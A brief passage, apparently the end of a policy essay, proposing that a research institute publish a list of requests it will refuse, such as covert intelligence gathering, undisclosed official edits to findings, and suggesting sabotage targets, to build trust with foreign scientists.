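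Finally, the institute should publish a short list of requests it will refuse. These could include gathering information for an agency while claiming only to do research, letting officials change its findings without telling readers, and suggesting targets for sabotage. Foreign scientists could not verify that the institute kept these promises, but they could ask about them before sharing anything, and staff would know when a colleague had broken one.
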